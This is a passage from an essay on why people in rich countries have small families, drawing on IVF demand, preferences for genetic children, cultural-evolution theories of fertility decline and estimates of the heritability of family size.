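American prices are much higher. Harvard Magazine's *The Baby Business* gave a price of up to $14,000 a cycle in the mid-2000s, which would make a birth cost about $47,000 at age 35 and $93,000 at 40. A surrogate cost another $30,000 to $120,000.

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance and that the couple can keep trying. But women whose first cycles fail probably have worse odds than average, and a 40-year-old who needs seven cycles will be older by the last one. Many couples stop well before seven. At 40, the chance of having a baby within three cycles is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, so most women who stop after three will have spent almost $10,000, even in Sweden, and have no baby.

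### How much couples will pay

Debora Spar, a Harvard Business School professor, told Harvard Magazine that the demand from people who want children and can't have them is "probably deeper and stronger than anything else". Sweden offers a way to test the strength of that demand, because its health insurance covers up to three IVF cycles for a childless woman only until she reaches an age limit, which varies by region. On the birthday she passes it, the price of a typical course of 2.7 cycles rises from about $327 to $8,775, roughly two months of an average couple's disposable income.

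Bögl and colleagues found that the number of childless women starting IVF each month fell at that birthday from 23.9 to 11.6 per 10,000. Women just below and just above the limit are otherwise much alike, so the price almost certainly caused the drop. If demand keeps falling along the same straight line, it reaches zero at

8,775 + 11.6 × (8,775 − 327) / 12.3 = about $16,700

That is a third of a couple's yearly disposable income for a course of treatment with about a 40% chance of a child. The straight line is a guess, and a few couples would surely pay far more. But two months' income was too much for about half of the women who would have started treatment under the insurance.

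Some of these couples may have wanted to pay but had no savings. Bögl and colleagues estimate that a shortage of ready cash could explain about a third of the drop among the poorest tenth. It can't explain much of the drop among the richest tenth, who by the same reasoning would pay at most about $20,000, or three months' income. Raising a child in Sweden costs around $135,000 after government benefits, so the full price of IVF adds only about 6% to what these couples were already prepared to spend. Someone who wanted descendants above everything would be unlikely to give up over that increase.

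Price seems to matter elsewhere too. ESHRE's *Halving fertility treatment costs could more than double births* reports on a comparison of 22 countries and regions, where halving what patients pay was associated with 2.67 times as many births from treatment. Countries that subsidize treatment may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the Swedish age limit.

### Couples who remain childless

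The US health department (HHS 2024) reports that about one in eight American women aged 15 to 49 has received infertility services. In Sweden, Bögl and colleagues estimate that one in eight women will have difficulty conceiving a first child. About three-quarters of those who start treatment have a child within eight years.

To find out what happens to the rest, Bögl and colleagues compared women who lost their first pregnancy after starting treatment with women whose first pregnancy led to a baby. Miscarriage is largely a matter of chance, so the two groups should have been similar beforehand, and their use of medication for anxiety and depression had been rising at the same rate. From two years after the pregnancy, the women who had lost it were 16% more likely to have taken such medication, although most of them later had a child. Among those still childless after five years, the increase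 was 48%. Their partners also took more medication.

Ten years after the lost pregnancy, 30% of the married couples who remained childless had divorced, compared with 20% of those whose first pregnancy succeeded. Bögl and colleagues estimate that infertility itself raised the likelihood of divorce by about six percentage points. The childless women did not end up better off financially either. Mothers' earnings fell by more than half around the birth but caught up within about seven years.

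The 48% figure is less reliable than the 16%, because women who stay childless for five years may differ from the others in health or in how long they kept trying. Grief over the miscarriage could also explain some of the harm. But the results were similar when Bögl and colleagues compared women who conceived within three months of starting treatment with women who did not.

All of these women were trying for their first child. The records show that wanting a child and having none does lasting damage, but they don't show whether the child had to be genetically related, or whether a couple with two children would suffer in the same way if they couldn't have a third.

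### Why people want the child to be genetically theirs

*The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women* (Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues, 2017) surveyed couples who had just had their first appointment at one of two Belgian fertility clinics. Of the 195 people who replied, 98% preferred a child who was genetically their own. Thirty percent of the women and 42% of the men wanted only a genetic child, while 36% of the women and 26% of the men would consider a non-genetic child if they had to.

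The respondents also rated possible reasons for preferring a genetic child. The table shows the average importance of some of them, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Reason | Importance |
|---|---|
| To experience a natural process | 6.1 |
| To avoid legal doubts or interference from a genetic parent | 4.4 |
| To protect the couple's relationship | 4.3 |
| To procreate one's genes | 3.5 |
| To bond with the child | 3.5 |
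| To prevent social stigma | 1.0 |

Even the 3.5 for procreating one's genes overstates how much people cared about genes as such, because that category included wanting to recognize oneself in the child and wanting to know that one is fertile. But some of the desire for a "natural process" may be a desire for genetic descendants, because that category covered having a child who represents the union of both partners, as well as conceiving through sex.

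Both men and women thought it more important for the child to be genetically related to their partner than to themselves. This fits poorly with the idea that people want to spread their own genes, since a partner's genes add nothing to one's fitness. A genetic tie might make the partner a more devoted parent, as Hendriks and colleagues suggest, which would help one's children survive. But a person who cared mainly about fitness would still care more about their own genetic tie to the child.

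Philosophers have debated whether it is reasonable to prefer a genetically related child. *Postmenopausal Motherhood Reloaded* summarizes an argument by Neil Levy and Lotz that the preference is misguided. In their view, a couple express their love by deciding to raise a child together, and the child's genes have no part in that. They also object that the preference encourages parents to think of children as property. Heidi Mertes holds that a genetic link is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valuable relationship with a child. But *Biogenetic ties and parent‐child relationships* quotes her granting that resemblance creates a bond and that there is something romantic about mixing two people's genomes. If these are the attractions of genetic parenthood, a couple can have all of them with one child.

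### Choosing a donor or adopting

People who say they prefer a genetically related child may still trade genetic parenthood for something else. *The relative importance of genetic parenthood* (2019) asked 173 Dutch and Belgian patients with severe infertility to choose between imaginary treatments that differed in cost, safety, pregnancy rate and whether the child would be genetically theirs. Genetic parenthood had no clear effect on their choices. The researchers estimated that patients would give it up to save €3,500 or to raise the pregnancy rate by 18%.

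This result is hard to reconcile with the 98% in the earlier survey, but the two groups were in different positions. Nearly everyone in the earlier survey still expected to be able to have a genetic child, and nobody asked them what they would give up for one. Patients with severe infertility had more reason to think about alternatives, though their choices were hypothetical.

A woman whose goal was fitness would accept the trade only if the money she saved went towards another attempt with her own eggs. Treatment with a donor's egg would give her no genetic children, whether the chance of pregnancy was 20% or 38%.

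*A conceptual framework for patient-centered fertility treatment* reports interviews with couples, one of which had ruled out donors altogether, while others preferred their own eggs and sperm but might turn to a donor if treatment failed. Partners can also disagree. *Priorities for family building among patients and partners seeking treatment for infertility* compared partners' priorities in 59 couples. The woman ranked becoming a parent "one way or another" higher than the man did in 31 couples, and the man ranked it higher in 22. The man placed more importance on the child having his genes in 35 couples, and the woman did in 13.

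Some couples keep trying with their own eggs and sperm because nobody has seriously discussed the alternatives with them. Kirkman-Brown and Martins (2020) argue in *‘Genes versus children’* that doctors usually begin by offering to help couples have "their own child", and that couples with poor prospects may then go through repeated failed IVF cycles without considering donation or adoption. If so, repeated IVF is a less reliable sign of how much people care about having a genetically related child than it appears.

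A couple who refuse to adopt may have reasons other than wanting a genetically related child. Adoption also means legal checks, a long wait and often an older child who has been through a difficult time, and the couple miss pregnancy and the first months. Donor eggs or sperm are a clearer comparison, since the woman can still be pregnant and raise the child from birth.

In interviews for *‘Doing’ kinship*, most parents who had used donors thought genetics was irrelevant to bonding with their children but relevant to whether a child resembled the father. Most also wanted the same donor for all their children so that the children would be full siblings, although this passes on no more of either parent's genes than using different donors would.

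*Single fathers' experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy* describes a similar choice. Several of the men used one woman's egg and another woman's womb, although a single woman could have provided both without changing the man's genetic share in the child. One father, who was concerned about the bond and wanted the child to be clearly his, said he felt more comfortable if the surrogate was "just growing my baby".

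### Embryos in the freezer

Someone who wanted as many genetic descendants as possible would keep having children after the first. According to Chambers, IVF is very good at ending childlessness but not at raising the number of children women have. Much of this is because patients start late. UK patients are nearly 35 on average when they begin, and a woman who has her first child at 40 may be unable to have another. Subsidies for childless couples also tend to end with the first birth. People who stop at one child after IVF therefore often do so involuntarily.

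Leftover embryos are a better test. Suppose our couple needed IVF for both children and still had three embryos in storage. They would already have gone through the hormones and egg collection and paid most of the expense. HFEA puts the chance of a birth at 38% per embryo transferred if the woman was under 35 when her eggs were collected. At that rate, transferring all three would give the couple about 1.1 more children on average, or somewhat fewer if the clinic had already used the best embryos.

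If the couple didn't want to raise another child, they could give the embryos to people who did. Any resulting child would carry as many of the couple's genes as the two at home, and someone else would pay for everything. Yet in 2024, when about 53,000 patients had IVF in Britain, only some 210 babies, or about 1% of IVF births, came from donated embryos or from embryos made with both donor eggs and donor sperm. That number also depends on how many people want donated embryos, and not every patient has spare embryos. Even so, people who had gone to such lengths to have genetic children rarely gave embryos away to have more of them.

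Egg freezing can also be compared with egg donation, because both involve the same injections and operation. In 2024 about 5,580 women in the UK froze eggs to keep the chance of having a child themselves, more than three times the roughly 1,660 who donated eggs to let someone else have one. Some women who freeze eggs are too old to donate, and many others may have too few eggs to share. But a woman whose goal was to have descendants would have good reason to donate in her twenties, long before she thought of freezing any.

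### A child without a genome

Some writers on AI risk ask whether parents would stop loving a child who no longer had a genome. Suppose technology replaced a girl's body and brain with silicon but preserved her memories, sense of humour and fear of the dark. Most parents would presumably still love her. If so, they love the girl herself, and her DNA matters much less to them than it would to someone who wanted copies of their genes.

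But the question is about a child the parents already love, while a couple choosing between IVF and a donor have no child yet. A man could insist beforehand on a genetically related child and still love whatever child he ended up with. People are also poor at predicting their feelings about ordinary misfortunes, let alone about something that has never happened to anyone.

Losing a genome also differs somewhat from losing descendants. Parents who wanted great-grandchildren might love the girl as much as ever and still be very upset that she could no longer have children. The thought experiment shows that parental love can outlast the genetic tie, but it can't show that parents never wanted the tie for its own sake.

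IVF mix-ups come closer to a real test. Clinics occasionally use the wrong sperm or embryo, and a woman gives birth to a child who is not genetically related to one or both of the intended parents. *In vitro fertilisation mix-ups and contested parenthood* reports that Singapore's Court of Appeal has allowed these parents to sue for "loss of genetic affinity". The court recognized the missing genetic tie as a real loss, although parents can feel it and still love the child.

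### Which goal fits best?

Most of this behaviour makes sense if people want to raise a child of their own. That would explain why childlessness makes so many people ill, why many couples would accept a donor if they had to, and why parents by donor conception usually regard the children as theirs. It would also explain why patients never rated the chance of pregnancy above the risk to the child's health in the studies reviewed in *Driving factors in treatment decision-making of patients seeking medical assistance for infertility*.

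Many people also want a child who shares their biology, and about a third of the Belgian patients would accept nothing else. This is evidence against the claim that people don't care about genetic relatedness at all. But one child can satisfy that desire. A desire for as many gene copies as possible fits the evidence badly, because it would lead people to use or donate every healthy embryo and to put their own genetic tie ahead of their partner's.

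Natural selection can explain both the desire to raise a child and the desire for a biological tie, even if people don't have fitness as a goal or any idea of what a gene is. For nearly all of human history, a woman who gave birth was the baby's genetic mother, so tenderness towards the baby she had carried was enough to make her care for her own genetic child. A man could be less certain, and men who favoured children who looked like them, or the children of faithful partners, would have wasted less effort on other men's children.

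## Mismatch, divergent goals and cultural transmission as explanations

People still have the desires that gave their ancestors large families, but in rich countries those desires now lead to small ones. Writers usually explain this as either a mismatch or a case of divergent goals. A mismatch occurs when evolved traits produce harmful or unproductive results in conditions unlike those in which they evolved, as when a taste for sugar rots people's teeth. In the divergent goals explanation, people understand their options well enough but want things other than more descendants. Whether the two explanations actually conflict depends on what people like our couple with the spare bedroom think and want, and on how such motives evolved.

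### Why selection favoured many motives instead of one

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky imagines creatures that care only about inclusive fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, and they would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren until they became a net drain on the family, then kill themselves. Natural selection favoured only fitness, so it may seem odd that it didn't produce such creatures.

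One reason humans didn't evolve to pursue genetic fitness directly is that our ancestors had no concept of it. The theory of natural selection is less than two centuries old, and inclusive fitness dates from the 1960s. The concept alone would also have been little use to a forager who didn't know which foods, mates and allies led to more descendants. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people can want as many grandchildren as possible without knowing any biology. In Genesis, for example, God blesses Abraham by promising him descendants as numerous as the stars.

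Slow feedback is a better reason. It takes about fifty years to find out how many grandchildren a way of life produces, and luck hides most of the effect. Suppose people raise four children on average, with a standard deviation of two, and some habit adds 1%, or 0.04 of a child. For that difference to reach two standard errors, an observer would have to compare n people with the habit and n without it, where

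2 × √(2 × 2² / n) = 0.04, so n = 20,000

No forager knew 40,000 people, but selection can act on effects that nobody observes. If a gene variant gains 1% on its rival every generation, it spreads from one in a thousand to half the population in about 700 generations. Symons (1990) likewise points out in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that effects too small to detect can matter greatly over evolutionary time.

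Animals didn't need to understand any of this, because they could respond to easily detected cues. An apple tastes good immediately, while the fat it helps to build may save a life months later. Animals learned from such immediate rewards long before any of them could plan. When our ancestors began to plan, Yudkowsky argues, they planned how to get the food, sex and allies they already wanted. Selection works by small changes, and adding foresight to existing desires was a much smaller change than replacing them all with a single goal.

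Symons agrees with Tooby and Cosmides that a brain cannot be a general fitness maximizer, which would be like a chess program that consisted only of the rule "win". Yudkowsky thinks such a brain is possible in principle if it has enough knowledge. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero weakens the chess comparison. In 2017 it learned to play far better than any human, starting with the rules, a search procedure and a reward for winning. But it learned from tens of millions of games against itself, whereas a person has one life and may die before the result is known. The obstacle for our ancestors was probably a lack of feedback and knowledge, not an incoherent goal. That obstacle is much smaller for people today, who can read what demographers have learned from millions of other lives.

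### Old motives in new surroundings

Mismatch can occur even when people know the relevant facts. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, give the example of Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups and later had little sexual interest in one another. Humans seem to lose sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in their first few years. For most of human history those people were mainly siblings, so the loss of interest prevented inbreeding. In the kibbutz it ruled out suitable partners, even though the young adults knew they weren't related.

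People can also put a lot of intelligence and effort into satisfying a mismatched desire. Symons describes the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back, for a supply that would last twelve hours. Men who smoked heavily owned less, and men who owned less had more trouble finding wives.

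Evidence from rural Poland, like the fall in French births long before the pill, counts against the simplest mismatch account, that contraception separated sex from babies. *Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use* found that among women past childbearing age, those who had used artificial contraceptives did not have significantly fewer children than those who had not. Women who had used any method did have fewer children, mainly because of methods that track the fertile days of the month. Couples who rely on those methods usually have to go without sex on some days when they want it.

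So a mismatch account needs other motives besides sexual desire. It must say which ones now lead to fewer births, and what changed.

### How small families began

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) separates three questions: why some people first began having small families, how the habit spread, and why it lasts. Much of the disagreement between theories comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

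Kaplan's theory, that foragers evolved to match their number of children to what each child needed, mainly concerns the beginning of the fertility decline. Suppose parents have twelve units of time and food to give, and keep investing in each child as long as more would clearly improve its prospects. If extra training stops helping a young forager after two units, the parents can raise six children. If schooling in a market economy keeps helping up to six units, the same rule leads them to have two, even though their ambitions for each child haven't changed.

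Changes in poor countries fit this account fairly well. Vogl (2013), in *Differential Fertility, Human Capital, and Development*, used data from 48 developing countries. Before 1960, children from larger families had richer parents and got more schooling. By the end of the century, both patterns had reversed. Rising education in the parents' generation accounted for half of the reversal, while growth in national income, women's work and better health did not explain it. Vogl attributes the change to growing rewards for skill.

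Parents may also be ambitious for themselves. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture evolves, proposed that people compete to become "cultural parents", whose ideas and habits others adopt. Only one person can run a company, while most people can have a baby, so competition for the top job is fierce and those who put off children have an advantage. Many more people watch the winners, such as managers and teachers, than watch a mother of six, so the winners' way of life can reach the next generation through employees and pupils even if they have no children.

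The psychologist Lesley Newson and colleagues suggest that people encourage their relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage anyone else. For example, a woman's aunt may ask when she will have another baby, while her colleagues ask whether she has applied for a promotion. On this account, the slight bias, together with natural selection, can keep large families normal in a village full of relatives. As people move to towns and spend more time with strangers, they hear less of this encouragement, and the family size they consider normal can gradually fall without anybody arguing for small families.

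Relatives do not always favour more births, though. In *Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland*, people whose maternal grandmother was alive when they were 15 later had more children, but the results for other relatives were mixed, perhaps because siblings competed for land and spouses. Newson's theory depends on relatives encouraging births on balance, which may not be true everywhere.

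### How they spread and why they last

It is hard to tell why a successful person succeeded, so people tend to copy many of that person's habits at once. If the best hunter had nine children, young men who copied him would have ended up with large families. Copying leads to small families when the most admired people spent their twenties at university and had two children at 35. This can happen even if nobody wants a small family, because someone might copy the career and have fewer children as a result.

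Prestige copying explains the spread of low fertility much better than its origin. As Colleran notes, the models generally assume that high-status people already have fewer children. They therefore need something like Kaplan's theory, or competition for top positions, to explain why.

Schools may lead people to have smaller families even when nobody teaches anything about family size. Ihara and Feldman modelled a population in which parents have a slight tendency to pass on a liking for education. The children of these parents spend more time with teachers and pick up ideas about family size from them instead of from their parents. A later model by Borenstein and colleagues, which connects several communities, predicts that a less educated community will start having smaller families sooner if it has contact with better-educated neighbours. Consistent with this, fertility tended to fall at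 about the same time in European provinces that shared a language, and the Amish, who limit outside influences, still have large families.

"Cultural drift" has two meanings in this debate. Colleran uses it in a technical sense to mean random change in which habits are common. Drift is strong when many people copy a few. If a thousand villages each follow their own elders, a chance change in one village hardly affects the average. If they all follow the same ten film stars, one star's change of taste can affect everybody.

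The economist Robin Hanson uses the term for a broader argument. Hanson argues that for most of history, many small cultures lived close to famine, disease and war, and those with harmful customs tended to die out or copy their neighbours. The world now has fewer distinct cultures, which change faster and rarely fail, so harmful customs can spread widely before anything corrects them. Hanson treats low fertility as the leading example. The argument explains why nothing has stopped the fall, but not why norms moved towards smaller families almost everywhere. Random drift should have moved some rich countries towards families of five children, so Hanson's theory also needs a steady pressure towards smaller families from schooling, status or wages.

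Small families might also last because they help countries, even though they reduce the fitness of the people who have them. Lower fertility raises the share of working-age adults for a time, which can make a country richer, and rich countries attract migrants and imitators. Colleran describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which low fertility lasts only if new ways of life that go with small families keep appearing.

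### Testing the explanations in Bangladesh

The best-known direct comparison of these theories comes from Matlab, the Bangladeshi district with the family planning programme, where births per woman fell from 6.7 in 1966 to 2.6 in 2010. The anthropologist Mary Shenk and colleagues compared three groups of explanations for the decline. Parents may have fewer children because more of them survive, because children cost more and education pays better, or because people pick up a preference for small families from others.

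In *Study on human fertility models find those based on economics* (2013), Haq reports that researchers interviewed 799 women aged 20 to 64 who had been married for at least five years. They combined this survey with records on about 225,000 people and examined 64 variables.

They then compared how well statistical models based on each group of explanations accounted for the women's family sizes. Adding variables never makes a model fit worse, so comparisons like this need a penalty for complexity. The best-known score is Akaike's information criterion,

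AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate and L is the probability it gives to the data. A lower score is better. Adding three variables improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than three.

Economic variables predicted how many children women had much better than mortality or cultural variables did, whether the researchers counted all births or only surviving children. Women who had moved to cities and earned more had fewer children. The mortality and cultural variables also received some support, and in Medical Xpress (2013) Shenk described the three explanations as interwoven.

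The result is less decisive than it looks, because education could belong in two of the groups. Shenk's team treated it as economic, but one of its members, Nurul Alam, told Haq that educated women may also learn to favour small families. A comparison between women can also miss a change that affects all of them. Suppose a radio serial persuades every woman in a district to have three fewer children, while higher earnings lead some of them to have half a child fewer than the rest. The serial has six times the effect, but comparing the women would show only the effect of earnings.

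Something like this may have happened in Bangladesh. *Geographic disparities and determinants of fertility outcomes in Bangladesh* reports that national fertility fell from 6.3 births per woman in 1975 to 3.3 by 2000, despite limited early economic and social progress, and attributes most of the decline to the national family planning programme.

Later researchers have tried to separate the effects of people's own characteristics from those of their surroundings. Colleran and colleagues compared 22 Polish communities in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2014). Fertility fell substantially faster where average education was higher, even after allowing for each woman's own characteristics. They think less educated women were probably picking up new ideas from better-educated neighbours. But women in one town may also face the same wages and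 house prices, and Colleran concedes in her review that such results can fit either a cultural or an economic explanation.

Two other studies support individual or economic explanations. *A data-driven approach shows that individuals' characteristics are more important* (2023) found that people's own characteristics were better predictors of how many children they wanted than their social networks were. *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* (2024) found lower fertility where people were more involved in markets, though income had no consistent relation to fertility. Market involvement had close to zero effect among foragers and a strong effect in the most market-oriented populations, so markets may affect fertility only once they become a regular part of life.

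The longest comparison favours a cultural explanation. *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (2025) confirms that countries with more education, higher incomes and lower mortality have fewer births. But over the past sixty years, fertility has not fallen much more in the countries that improved most on these measures than in the others. The paper argues that marriage and inheritance customs, along with the spread of norms, help explain this discrepancy.

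Economic conditions seem to predict well which people in a place have small families, while culture probably has more to do with when the whole place shifts to small families. None of these researchers tested whether people were trying to have descendants. A couple who want to maximize their fitness and a couple who want two happy children could both respond to school fees by having fewer children.

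### How mismatch and divergent goals fit together

Most of these theories can be read as mismatch accounts, because each describes a motive or a way of learning that used to produce many descendants and now produces few. Mismatch explains why parental ambition leads to two children instead of six. The divergent-goals account describes the ambition itself, which is for children to do well rather than to be numerous. Both accounts can be true of the same parents, just as the Efe smokers' desire for tobacco was both mismatched and real.

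Symons objects to saying that modern behaviour has gone "off track". He argues that a six-fingered hand departs from the normal human design, but people who have few children don't, because maximizing fitness was never part of that design. The objection is sound if fitness isn't a goal, but mismatch alone can't establish that, because someone who wanted descendants could also act on outdated beliefs. The villagers in Burkina Faso who thought twice as many children died as really did might have had extra children as insurance. Parents who wrongly believed that a third child would ruin the first two might have too few children to meet their goal.

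A creature that wanted reproductive fitness would adjust to its new surroundings once it knew the facts, while one whose motives don't include fitness can learn the same facts and carry on as before.

Symons thinks most people consciously choose to have far fewer children than they could. They already know the most important fact, which is that they could have more. They can see couples of ordinary means who do, but few copy them.

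### Applying the test to our couple

A researcher with a large budget could find out what our couple want by correcting their beliefs, removing the costs and watching what they do. She could begin by showing them the Uppsala records, in which people from large families left more descendants than people from small ones. If the couple had stopped at two in order to have more great-grandchildren, the records should upset them and make them reconsider. If they find the records interesting but don't reconsider, they didn't have that goal, so a mistake about how to reach it can't explain why they stopped at two.

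Next she pays for a nanny, school fees and a bigger house, and guarantees that neither career will suffer. Since money can't make pregnancy painless, she offers a surrogate too. The couple may well have a third child, but that wouldn't settle the matter, because people who have always wanted three would do the same.

So she leaves the offer open. If the couple wanted three children, they will stop there and enjoy having the nanny, but if they wanted descendants, they will ask about a fourth and a fifth, and the husband will look into donating sperm.

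The same method can help to separate the other explanations, because each predicts that a different change would lead to a third child.

| Explanation | Why the couple stop at two | What should lead to a third |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake about fitness | They think two well-educated children will give them more grandchildren | Learning that this is unlikely |
| Investment in skills | A third child would take time and money from the first two | Free childcare and education |
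| Competition for status | More leave would cost one of them a promotion | Employers who promote parents just as quickly |
| Loss of kin influence | Nobody close to them suggests another child | Living near relatives who do |
| Copying admired people | The families they admire have two | Admired friends having four |

Real policies have tried only parts of this. Cash and nursery places cover some of the costs of raising children, and births have risen by a fraction of a child per woman. Sperm donation spares men nearly all the expense and work of raising a child, yet very few men donate. Telling parents how family size affects the number of their descendants would be an inexpensive experiment and a fairer test of the goal claim than another baby bonus, because a bonus appeals to anyone who wants a child for any reason.

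### A wish for the family line to continue

People may have a partial or unspoken goal connected with descent. In their study of Tibetan marriage, Crook and Crook expected people to be "endeavouring consciously or unconsciously to optimize their reproductive success". They compared Tibetans who shared a spouse with those who did not, and concluded that sharing increased fitness in some conditions. Symons replies that counting births can't reveal such a goal, because many motives could produce the same number of births. But even an unconscious goal should make people change their behavior when circumstances change, so small families and the shortage of sperm donors are strong evidence against an unconscious wish for as many descendants as possible.

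People may have the more modest goal of continuing their family line, without caring how many descendants they have. This possibility is harder to dismiss, and it would explain why some infertile couples insist on a genetic child and are then satisfied with one.

It might even explain stopping at two. Suppose that in every generation 20% of people have no children, 20% have one, 40% have two and 20% have three, for an average of 1.6. Let q be the chance that one person's line eventually dies out. That happens if the person has no children or if every child's line dies out, so

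q = 0.2 + 0.2q + 0.4q² + 0.2q³

The relevant solution is q = 0.30, so a couple with one child has a 30% risk that their line will end. With two children the risk is 0.30², or 9%, and with three it is just under 3%. These figures assume that the children's lives are independent and that descendants don't marry one another. A third child would lower the risk by about six percentage points, which might not seem worth another eighteen years of parenting to someone who cared only moderately about the line.

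The goal of continuing one's line and a simple liking for two children can lead to the same family, so the evidence has to come from people whose line is in danger. *Life Course Timing of Mortality Exposure and Fertility Behavior* (2025) cites research in which bereavement, or even thinking about death, made people want more children or want them sooner. We would expect this if people cared about their line, but grieving people may also want comfort and company. It would be stronger evidence if the death of a nephew had a larger effect than the death of an equally close friend.

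A stronger test would look at choices that continue a person's genetic line without providing any family life. If men want their line to survive, childless men should be much keener than fathers to donate sperm, and keenest of all if their brothers and sisters are childless too. Some of the rejected Danish applicants who had almost given up on having children fit this description. But only about one man in 1,100 in Britain is a donor. Suppose a fifth of men would otherwise never have children. Even if all donors came from this group, only one in 220 of its members would be donating. Many men learn that they will stay childless only when they are too old to donate, but if the wish for a surviving line were strong and common, far more of them would have donated at 25 as a precaution.

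## Is selection already raising fertility again?

Couples who want four children usually leave more descendants than couples who want one. If children partly inherit the desire for a large family, it should become more common with each generation, and births should rise. Some researchers therefore think low fertility is temporary. Most populations have had small families for only a few generations, which these researchers consider too little time for selection to have raised fertility again.

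How fast selection could raise fertility depends on how much of the variation in family size is inherited, and on how much larger the typical child's family is than the average family.

### Heritability

The heritability of family size is the share of its variation, within one population, that comes from genetic differences:

h² = V_A / V_P

V_P is the total variance in family size. V_A is the part due to gene effects that add up, which children reliably inherit from their parents. A heritability of 0.3 means that these effects account for 30% of the variance in family size, not 30% of any one person's family size. If every couple in a country had exactly two children, there would be no variance to explain, however many genes affected fertility.

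The simplest way to estimate the heritability of family size is to compare twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so researchers double the difference between the correlations in family size for the two kinds of twins. If identical twins' family sizes correlate at 0.35 and fraternal twins' at 0.20, the estimated heritability is 2 × 0.15, or 0.30. This method overestimates heritability if identical twins' family sizes are more alike for social reasons, such as spending more time together.

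*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reports that fertility seems to have been only weakly heritable before the demographic transition. One would expect this, because selection should long ago have made the most fertile variants universal. Among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, heritability rose from almost nothing to between 0.4 and 0.5 as the transition proceeded. A likely reason is that a woman's fondness for babies had little effect on how many she bore when sex led to births regardless, but a large effect once couples could choose. Birth control may therefore have exposed the desire for children to much stronger selection than before.

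### One generation of selection

Animal breeders predict the change in a trait from one generation to the next with the breeder's equation,

R = h² × S

where R is the response, or change in the average. S, the selection differential, is the gap between the average for parents, counting each parent once per child, and the average for everyone.

Take 100 women, of whom 20 have no children, 20 have one, 40 have two and 20 have three. They average 1.6. Of their 160 children, 20 are only children, 80 come from families of two and 60 from families of three, so the average child comes from a family of

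(20 × 1 + 80 × 2 + 60 × 3) / 160 = 2.25

The selection differential is 2.25 − 1.6 = 0.65. With a heritability of 0.3, the response is 0.3 × 0.65, or about 0.2 of a child, which raises the next generation's average to 1.8. If nothing else changed, the average would pass 2.1 in the third generation, after about ninety years.

The calculation assumes that children grow up in conditions like their parents', so that the same genes matter as much as before. It also assumes that the 0.3 reflects genes whose effects add up, rather than upbringing or combinations of genes that break up when parents pass them on, and that the variants that raise family size have no offsetting drawback. It treats fathers like mothers and ignores migration. Running it for three generations also requires the heritability and the spread of family sizes to stay constant.

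### Evidence from twins and DNA

Twin studies mostly support a figure near 0.3. *Genetics and Reproductive Behaviour* (Mills and Tropf, 2024) gives a range of 24–43% for women's number of children and 24–28% for men's, though some researchers found no genetic effect in the United States or in certain Danish cohorts. For women's age at first birth, estimates range from almost zero to 35%.

A newer method uses DNA from unrelated people to test whether those who share slightly more variants also have more similar family sizes. In the first such study of fertility, which looked at Dutch and British women, common variants accounted for an estimated 10% of the variation in number of children and 15% of the variation in age at first birth. These figures are lower than the twin estimates, partly because the method misses rare variants.

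*Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* describes a search among 785,604 Europeans that found 43 regions of the genome linked to number of children or childlessness. These regions are also linked to age at puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis and age at menopause, so part of what people inherit is probably the ability to conceive. Desires, ideals and expectations about family size also seem to be heritable. Collins and Page cite American heritability estimates of 0.24 to 0.76.

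Mills and Tropf report that pooling genetic data on 35,062 people from six countries and several generations hid up to 75% of the genetic effects on number of children, but none of those on height. The genes associated with large families seem to differ by place and period, whereas much the same genes make people tall everywhere. If a variant increases family size among women born in 1930 but not among their granddaughters, the gains from selection won't accumulate as the breeder's equation assumes.

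### Earlier births on Île aux Coudres

The best evidence that selection has changed human reproduction within a few generations comes from Île aux Coudres, a small island in the St Lawrence River in Quebec. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues studied the island's family records and found that women's age at first birth fell by about four years over 140 years. They used the whole family tree to separate genetic from other influences. *The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland* reports that they concluded the change was probably genetic.

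*Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population* (Pelletier, Pigeon and colleagues, 2017) later estimated that age at first birth explained 15.9% of the variation in individuals' contributions to population growth over 108 years. The genetic part of the trait accounted for more than a third of that.

Relatives share farms and customs as well as genes, and a statistical model can wrongly attribute the effects of farms and customs to genes. Couples on the island also didn't limit births, so starting four years earlier usually meant having more children. In a rich country today, a couple who want two children can start at 24 or 28 and have two either way.

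Mills and Tropf report that genes associated with early motherhood have also spread in modern Britain and the Netherlands. Yet since the 1970s, the age at which women in most industrial countries have their first child has risen by four or five years. Schooling, paid work and contraception delayed motherhood, and their effect was far larger than that of any selection for having children earlier.

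### Forecasts of a recovery

In *What if fertility decline is not permanent?*, Burger and DeLong (2016) object to the common assumption that the demographic transition cannot reverse. They suggest three ways fertility might rise. Selection could favour variants that lead to more children. A large and diverse population might fail to maintain a single small-family norm. Modernization also needs ever more resources, and if those run short, the conditions that keep families small may not last.

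Collins and Page turned the first of these into numbers. The United Nations' model assumes that once a country has completed the transition, its fertility fluctuates around a long-run average. They replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation, using a heritability of 0.3 and spreading each generation's response over six five-year steps:

new f = f + (0.3 / 6) × (θ − f)

Here f is the current fertility rate and θ is the average size of the family that children come from. By the end of the century, fertility reaches 2.46 in Europe, compared with 1.83 under the original model, and 2.67 in North America, compared with 1.85. The world's population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

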